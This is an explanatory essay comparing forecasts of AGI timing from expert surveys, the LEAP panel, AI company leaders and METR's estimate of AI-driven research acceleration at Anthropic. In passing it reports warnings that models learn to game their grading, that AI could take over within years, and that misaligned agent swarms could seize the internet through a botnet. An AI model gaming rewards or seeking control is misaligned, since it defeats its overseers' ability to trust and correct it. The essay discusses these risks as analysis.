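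The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the answers contradict one another in other ways. In *AI Impacts Survey*, he calls it absurd that the median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after HLMI. By definition, HLMI already does everything better than people, and he doubts that a machine built so differently from a brain would be only slightly better. "Vastly" sets a higher bar, so the answers don't strictly contradict one another, but they suggest that many respondents had not thought through what HLMI would mean.

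### Researchers who did not answer

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, and about 15 per cent of those it contacted took the survey. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one critic worried that respondents might differ from non-respondents. The critic suggested inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and offering them $100 each, since the survey had apparently spent about $138,000 paying respondents $50 each. AI Impacts had already tried offering $100, and if anything the response rate fell.

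Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025). She cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26 per cent, though a survey sent to more than 20,000 people would be expected to get only about 10 per cent. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4 per cent.

Whether people's opinions affected their decision to take part matters more than the response rate, since a higher rate would not rule out bias. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gave people little reason to accept or decline because of their views on AI risk. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents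 who had thought little about the subject gave a median 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

Most of this evidence concerns the forecasts of risk, which drew the most criticism, but some concerns dates. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84 per cent as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for this would move the HLMI date slightly earlier.

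The 85 per cent who did not reply might have answered differently, and even a modest difference could matter. Suppose they would have given HLMI an average chance of 40 per cent by 2047, while the respondents gave 50. The average for everyone would be 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 40, or 41.5 per cent, and the date for a 50 per cent chance would be later than 2047. AI Impacts has good reasons to think the bias is small, but it cannot measure it directly. The 69-year gap between answers to the questions about tasks and occupations is a more serious problem because it appears among the people who did reply.

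### Putting experts and superforecasters together

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI or other large risks. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another.

The organisers asked when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The median superforecaster put the chance at about 1 per cent by 2030, 21 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2100. The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so these forecasts are mainly useful as a record of what careful forecasters expected before then.

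The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in the summer of 2025 and is due to run for three years. It sends its members new questions roughly every month and sometimes repeats old ones to track whether the same people have changed their minds. AI Impacts, by contrast, mostly compares different samples of researchers.

The panel includes computer scientists, AI industry workers, economists, staff of policy think tanks and superforecasters. Members of the public also answer the questions. The table shows who responded to the second set of questions in August and September 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

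| Group | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 63 |
| Industry professionals | 57 |
| Economists | 60 |
| Think-tank research staff | 97 |
| **All experts** | **277** |
| Superforecasters | 58 |
| General public | 1,022 |

Fewer than a quarter of LEAP's experts were computer scientists, so its "median expert" is drawn from a much broader group than the authors AI Impacts surveys. Economists and policy researchers may know less about how AI models work, but they have more reason to think about cost and how firms adopt new technology.

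Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so much uncertainty would remain even if they all agreed on a central estimate. Murphy and colleagues also found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

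### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

LEAP's first report included a question about three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and do years of research in days or weeks. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 per cent chance.

The institute had asked the panel a different question, namely what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. Suppose one forecaster is certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid", and another thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that everyone will choose it and a 77 per cent chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23 per cent, though only the second thinks that most panelists might choose "rapid".

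Panelists will choose the "best match" of three scenarios, so many might choose the rapid one even if AI in 2030 could do only some of what it describes. A forecast of how many people will choose "rapid" is therefore not a forecast that AI will have all the abilities on the list.

A reader pointed out the mistake on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, and the forum writer titotal later published a detailed explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. People who still quote a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030 are using the uncorrected version.

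### LEAP's definition of AGI

LEAP asked for AGI dates in Wave 8 of its survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute's strict definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

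| | HLMI in the AI Impacts survey | AGI in LEAP Wave 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, physical or not | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Human standard | Human workers | A professional at the 90th percentile |
| Cost | Less than human workers | Up to five times as much as human labour |
| Availability | Only has to be feasible | On sale |
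| Test of arrival | None | More than half of LEAP panelists agree that it exists |
| Condition on the date | Science continues without major negative disruption | AGI arrives before 2100 |

LEAP's definition is easier to meet in some ways, since the AI needs no robot body and can cost more than the people it replaces. But an AI that beat top lawyers, programmers and accountants would not qualify if it still lagged behind good psychotherapists. The AI would also have to be on sale, which could delay the date if a company kept its best system for its own use.

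A footnote to the same post defines the milestone differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version sets a higher human standard and leaves out the cost limit, so someone using it could reasonably give a different date from someone using the main definition.

The panel predicted when most LEAP members would agree that AGI exists, which may happen after AGI first exists. Experts who dislike the term, or who raise their standards as AI improves, could delay agreement for years. LEAP is also due to end long before 2050, so the panelists had to imagine a future version of it.

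### What "AGI by 2050" means

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the median without stating that condition.

Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it does not arrive by then lowers the figure for every year.

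| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057–58 (estimated) | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median falls where the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent. That is halfway between the 50 per cent chance by 2050 and the 75 per cent chance by 2065, so a simple estimate puts the median in the late 2050s. The experts' median forecasts therefore imply that AGI will probably not arrive by 2050.

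This calculation treats the medians as if they came from one person, which can be misleading. Consider three invented panelists:

- Ana is certain that AGI will come before 2100 and gives 2070 as her median year.
- Ben gives an 80 per cent chance and, if it comes, 2050. His conditional quartiles are the same as LEAP's.
- Cleo gives a 40 per cent chance and, if it comes, 2030.

The group's median chance is 80 per cent and its median conditional year is 2050, as in LEAP. But Ana's overall median is 2070, Ben's is in the late 2050s, and Cleo's probability never reaches 50 per cent this century. The median of their overall dates is therefore 2070, more than a decade later than the calculation gives.

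The result can be closer if the people who are most certain of AGI also expect it earliest. Suppose Ana's year were 2035 instead, and Cleo gave a 60 per cent chance and a conditional median of 2080. Ana's overall median would be 2035, Ben's would still be in the late 2050s, and Cleo's would be near the end of the century, so the middle date would match the calculation. This pattern seems more likely, since someone who thinks AGI is close has less reason to doubt that it will arrive by 2100. The late 2050s are therefore a reasonable estimate, though the institute could get an exact figure by calculating each panelist's overall median.

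The superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80 per cent, with a conditional median of 2047. That implies a 40 per cent chance by 2047. If their dates are as spread out as the experts', their overall median is in the mid-2050s. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave about 21 per cent by 2050. The definitions and many of the people were different, but the chance has roughly doubled, and superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than LEAP's experts do.

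Compared with the AI Impacts survey, LEAP's conditional date of 2050 also looks more sceptical than the three-year difference suggests. AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date for a milestone that includes physical work, and they answered in 2023, without having seen the next two and a half years of progress. The difference may come partly from LEAP's broader mix of experts and partly from the need for most of the panel to agree.

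### Other forecasts from Wave 8

Wave 8 repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

Among people who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The changes were small, and 74 per cent of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. But the level that superforecasters most often chose as the most likely outcome moved from 7, which compares AI with credit cards, to 8, which compares it with electricity.

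In Wave 8, experts on average gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, but their median forecasts imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Comparing an average with a figure derived from medians is rough, but it suggests that some experts think AI could become as important as agriculture without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI. Anyone who uses the AGI date to judge when AI will transform society could therefore prepare too late.

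The panel also forecast AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation group METR measures this mainly with software tasks. When Wave 8 opened, the longest time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours.

| | Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
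|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. They expected an increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours within about eight months, but did not expect the increase from 3.4 to 8 hours until 2030, though each takes about 1.2 doublings. At the earlier pace, models would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

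The experts may have had good reasons to expect progress to slow down. Companies could run short of money or computers, and METR might struggle to measure longer tasks. Or they may have preferred cautious dates for events several years away. If so, the same caution probably affected their AGI forecast, which requires extrapolating much further than a forecast about an eight-hour programming task.

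After Wave 8, LEAP moved on to other subjects. Wave 9 covered dangers such as catastrophes and cybercrime (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*), and Wave 10 covered AI's possible effects on health, wealth and happiness (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The Wave 8 AGI forecasts predate the summer of 2026, when the Metaculus median for general AI moved to a date more than two years earlier.

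## Statements by AI company leaders and prominent researchers

Most heads of leading AI companies expect AGI decades sooner than LEAP's experts do. In August 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted it for the end of that year, and in October, Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said it was two to three years away. These leaders usually give no probability, often define the milestone loosely, and have money at stake.

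### What company leaders have said

Leaders mostly count in years from the day they speak. The table converts their statements into calendar dates.

| Speaker | Date of statement | Milestone in the speaker's terms | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Sept 2024 | Superintelligence | About 2030 to 2032, possibly longer |
| Altman | Aug 2026 | AGI | End of 2026 |
| Amodei | Aug 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Aug 2025 – Aug 2026 |
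| Amodei | Jan 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Jan 2027 – Jan 2028 |
| Amodei | Jan 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Jan 2027 – Jan 2028 at the earliest |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | AI with all the cognitive abilities of people | 50% chance by 2030 |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | The same | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, give or take a year |
| Hassabis | Oct 2026 | The same | Oct 2028 – Oct 2029 |
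| Musk | Mar 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 |
| Musk | Jan 2026 | The same | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |

In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues called it "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Heath interviewed OpenAI's leaders in August 2026 for the *Time* magazine article *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). Altman gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI in a long interview released the same day as Heath's article, according to *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

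OpenAI executives also said they were 80 per cent of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* on the Chinese business site 钛媒体. A company could meet that date without showing the system to anyone outside. The 80 per cent figure describes progress rather than the chance of success, and the last fifth could take longer than the rest.

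Altman's more dramatic phrases are little help with dates. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", yet the date he later gave for AGI, which normally comes before takeoff, fell 18 months after that essay. In July 2026 he claimed that the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human understanding and control, had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In a podcast released on 6 December, he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026).

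OpenAI's most specific timeline is a pair of internal goals that Altman announced in October 2025: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail to meet them. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met the first goal and was still aiming for the second.

The target date for the automated researcher is hard to reconcile with Altman's date for AGI. One would expect an AGI at the end of 2026 to be able to do AI research, but that researcher isn't due until 15 months later. Either Altman's AGI would be weaker than a good AI researcher, which is compatible with the words "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter, or at least one of the two dates is not a prediction.

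Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given short timelines since 2023, but his milestone has become much more demanding. In an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he required only that a model hold its own in conversation. He gave another version at Davos in January 2025, which Kanchwala cites in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote about millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates, all working at machine speed, which he thought could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

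In February 2026 Amodei told Patel he was about 90 per cent confident that a "country of geniuses" would exist within ten years, or by early 2036. He also had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three years, which puts his median around the start of 2029.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is about one dangerous ability, which AI could gain before or after reaching AGI.

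Hassabis used to give later dates for AGI than Altman or Amodei. In 2025 he often put it five to ten years away. According to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he thought in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years, in June he expected it in three to five, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three.

Between June and October, the midpoint of his forecast window moved about 14 months earlier. But his June forecast allowed for an error of a year, and the October window falls entirely within that range, so he may have changed his mind less than the headlines suggest. Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about which figures he gave earlier in the year.

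Hassabis is unusually clear about what he means by AGI. He requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" that a system could fail even if it could do most office work. Developers would train the system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Elon Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 as missed. At Davos in January 2026, Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, forecast the same milestone for a later date and added that AI would probably be smarter than all of humanity put together by 2030 or 2031.

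Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", without giving a date. That September he argued on a podcast that Meta should not plan for superintelligence in five years only to find that it was possible in three. This could be a good reason to build data centres early even if he thought three years unlikely.

Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia predicted in March 2024 that AI would be able to pass any human test within five years, and would count as AGI by that definition. According to 新智元, he said on an earnings call on 26 August 2026 that AGI had already been achieved "for many tasks", which is much narrower than what "general" usually means. He also saw little point in arguing about it while the industry could not agree on what intelligence was.

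Huang pointed to a perfect score by Nvidia's agent software on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that an AI must work out without instructions. Nvidia had added lasting memory and a supervising program to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30 per cent without them. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, objected that Nvidia's score came from the public demonstration games, not the benchmark itself.

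### Researchers outside company leadership

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 and predicted that AI would be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He had previously thought it was at least 30 to 50 years away. That July, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it could take from a few years to a couple of decades. According to Forbes Australia, Hinton said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence was closer than expected.

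At the same event Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, but that estimate was not limited to so short a period.

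"High" could mean many things here, since most people would call even a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the world high. If Christiano meant 20 per cent, he must think there is at least a 20 per cent chance that AI capable of taking over will exist by November 2029. That chance would be higher if he thinks people might keep control of such AI.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known critic of early dates. He argues that models trained mainly on text lack a working understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that making them larger will not fix this. In March 2024 he expected human-level AI to take at least a decade and probably much longer. By that October he said "several years if not a decade", which he pointed out was much the same as Altman's few thousand days. Their forecasts differed mainly in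 that LeCun thought it could also take far longer. AI Forecast Ledger still listed his "decade" forecast as open in September 2026.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. His argument draws partly on his time at Tesla, where he found that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9, took about as much work as the one before. Long jobs need high reliability at each step. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a job of 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it will finish 90 per cent of the time.

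Early in 2026 Karpathy wrote that coding agents had gone from basically not working to basically working since December. That statement was about coding and didn't give a new date for AGI, but his argument that AGI was a decade away had relied heavily on how poor agents were.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, and that reliable AI will need to combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Few company leaders have made predictions that are as easy to check.

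Recent progress has weakened some of these arguments more than others. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that models now write most of the code at leading AI companies, when four years earlier they could barely write one sensible line. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models were close to a dead end. But coding is unusually easy for AI to practise, because a program can be tested by running it. LeCun's point about the physical world and Karpathy's about reliability apply most to work where mistakes are harder to detect.

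### Comparing a remark with a median

Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2027 and someone who thinks the chance is 60 per cent can both truthfully say that it "could come by 2027", though the first person's median might be 2045. Amodei's "as little as" in January 2026 likewise gave only the early end of his forecast. He gave the middle in an interview the following month.

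Probabilities attributed to AI company leaders sometimes come from other people. In its comparison of expert groups, 80,000 Hours summarised the leaders' view in January 2025 as AGI in two to five years, and also as a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2026. The leaders had not jointly given that percentage. 80,000 Hours noted that the leaders' definition of AGI was unclear, so the figure depends on a judgement about what they meant as well as how confident they were.

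Even a range such as Hassabis's "two to three years" is ambiguous. His window is only 6 to 18 months earlier than the Metaculus median for general AI, which was April 2030 as of November 2026. If the window contains his median, he expects general AI slightly sooner than Metaculus does. But he may have named the period he thinks most likely. In early 2026, for example, Kokotajlo's most likely year was two years before his median. With the same gap, Hassabis's median would be around 2031, later than the Metaculus median. His milestone also differs from Metaculus's, which requires a robot to assemble a model car but doesn't require AI to produce an original theory of physics.

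News coverage adds its own bias because reporters are more likely to cover a leader who moves a forecast earlier than one who repeats last year's answer. A collection of press quotes will therefore overrepresent changed forecasts and striking dates. Metaculus and surveys record every forecast they receive, whether or not it is newsworthy.

### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

Predicting an early date for AGI helps AI companies raise money, recruit staff and justify buying computers. 新智元 directly linked Altman's date to OpenAI's plans to go public in 2027. It argued that OpenAI had to deliver AGI before then because a more valuable and profitable rival would already be public by that time. Investors will pay more for a company's shares if they believe it is four months from AGI than if they think it sells a good chatbot.

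Company leaders can try models months before the public does, and they know how much AI is helping their own researchers. 80,000 Hours says they have the best view of the next generation of AI. It also considers them among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, although they have been too optimistic. It guesses that AGI will arrive later than they say, perhaps by only a few years.

Inside knowledge helps more with near-term forecasts than with distant ones. A chief executive who has used next spring's model knows a good deal about AI next spring, but much less about AI in 2029. Altman told the podcast hosts in December that it was "hard to have a strong intuition" about what models much smarter than people could do, and how quickly. His date for AGI, the end of 2026, was four months away when he gave it, so private information could have played a large part in it, and a larger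 one than in Hassabis's forecast of 2028 or 2029.

Early dates could also be sincere without being well informed. People who already believed that AGI was near may have been more likely to start or join a company building it. If so, the leaders of AI companies would have given early dates even without a financial stake or access to unreleased models.

Some people who did not need investors to believe in AGI have also given early dates. Hinton shortened his forecast as he was leaving Google. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though he expected to lose his shares as a result. Commercial interest is therefore unlikely to explain early dates in general, though it could still explain why a particular leader says "this year" instead of "in three years".

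Hassabis is a less clear case. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become DeepMind's chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He told staff at the time that AGI was close. Two months later, when he no longer ran the business day to day, he gave his earliest date so far. But he still held a senior post at Alphabet and planned to spend more time on its drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, which had raised $2.1 billion in May, according to 澎湃新闻. Isomorphic's investors would also welcome a forecast that AI will soon transform science.

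### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei asked AI companies to slow how quickly they make models more capable. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that leaders of some of the other largest AI companies supported him within days. Altman argued that safety, not business pressure, had to determine how fast OpenAI moved, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). In December Altman called for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, because he was not very confident that it would go well for humanity.

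The leaders' calls for governments to restrict their product are evidence that they believe much of what they say, since they would have little reason to make such calls if early dates were only a sales pitch. The calls also fit well with the view that the leaders are drawing on inside knowledge, because Amodei's main reason was a speed-up that he and others had seen in their own companies.

Commercial motives could still explain warnings about AI and calls to limit it. Warning that a product may soon be dangerously powerful also advertises it, and a limit on every company would protect the leading companies from being overtaken. Quartz thought that Amodei's January 2026 essay read partly as "a positioning statement". Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has led people to accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape the rules in its own favour.

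The sacrifices leaders make are better evidence of their beliefs than the policies they ask for. Amodei's September plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed on its own only to the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The other two steps, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide, depend on other people. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement, and describes some voluntary first steps. Amodei still opposes a pause. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

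In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also objects that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages its rivals to race as well.

Outside evaluators may do more to settle the argument than any sacrifice by company leaders. If people with no shares in a company can watch it train models, they can report whether progress has sped up, and others can then check what the leaders know privately. The evaluators still couldn't confirm a forecast for a date several years away, because a leader who is sincere and right about the past six months can be wrong about the next three years.

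The calls for a slowdown also make the leaders' forecasts harder to judge. Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If governments adopted his plan and AGI then arrived two years later than he had predicted, nobody could tell from the delay alone whether his forecast had been too early or the plan had worked. The leaders gave most of their dates without saying whether they assumed such a slowdown.

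## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

If AI sets off a fast takeoff by improving its own software, people inside AI companies should see it first. For years, outsiders had to judge whether this was happening from benchmark scores and staff's accounts of their own productivity. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let the evaluation group METR examine its internal records, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

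### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measurement concerns what AI can do, not how much it helps researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which METR calculates in four steps:

1. METR collects tasks with answers that a computer can score, mostly in software. The original set had 170, from jobs of a few seconds to jobs of many hours.
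2. People with relevant skills do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as two hours long.
3. Each AI model attempts the same tasks several times.
4. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The curve can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

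where t is the length of the task, k sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. Suppose h is 10 hours and k is 0.86. The model then succeeds at 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, 36 per cent of 20-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 50-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent time horizon is two hours, a fifth of the 50 per cent one, which is about the ratio METR found in 2025.

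A time horizon of 10 hours refers to tasks that take a person 10 hours if they are new to the project. The model may need far less time. On some real tasks in the 2025 paper, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that their growth had risen from about threefold a year, before 2024, to about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Growth had not slowed by November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold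 a year.

Public models now have 50 per cent time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. The two figures aren't directly comparable because METR changed the tasks in between. Treating them as one trend would give a doubling time of 4.2 months.

METR needed new tasks because the old ones were becoming too easy for models. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model can do almost all the tasks, a few successes or failures on the longest ones can move its time horizon by hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that the tasks are all well defined, unlike much of what people do at work.

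Faster growth in time horizons also doesn't show that AI is speeding up research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's. It linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Human researchers could have caused that acceleration by finding one good new training method.

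### Anthropic's rate of progress

METR had better evidence at Anthropic, where its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

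Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

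The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficult the test questions are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

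The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

A single large jump could also look like faster growth. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in the spring, scored well above the earlier trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought at the time that chance or a much bigger model was more likely to explain this than AI making researchers more productive. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on the public models alone, one can still argue that progress jumped with Mythos but its pace did not change.

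METR also had scores for unreleased models, which make a jump alone less plausible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fit the points quite well. That would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. The missing material includes much of the bottleneck analysis and, according to Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher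 who did not work on the assessment, the reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration.

The estimate still has some value despite the redactions. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and its staff had not expected a large acceleration, so they were probably not just confirming what they already believed. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another team might have estimated 1.5 from the same data. METR also did not test the unreleased models itself.

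Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up its research understated what its own data suggested, even though company leaders may have a motive to exaggerate when they talk about AGI. In August it said publicly that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

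### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. One gets that figure by assuming that the causes of a speedup multiply, and giving AI 80 per cent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

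2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Everything else then contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15, and 1.74 × 1.15 = 2. Taking 80 per cent of the extra speed instead gives 1.8 for AI's part, so the choice of method matters much less than the inputs. If Anthropic's overall speedup is only 1.3, AI's part is 1.2, and if the overall speedup is 3, AI's part is 2.4. If the overall speedup is 2 but AI caused only half of it, AI's part is 1.4.

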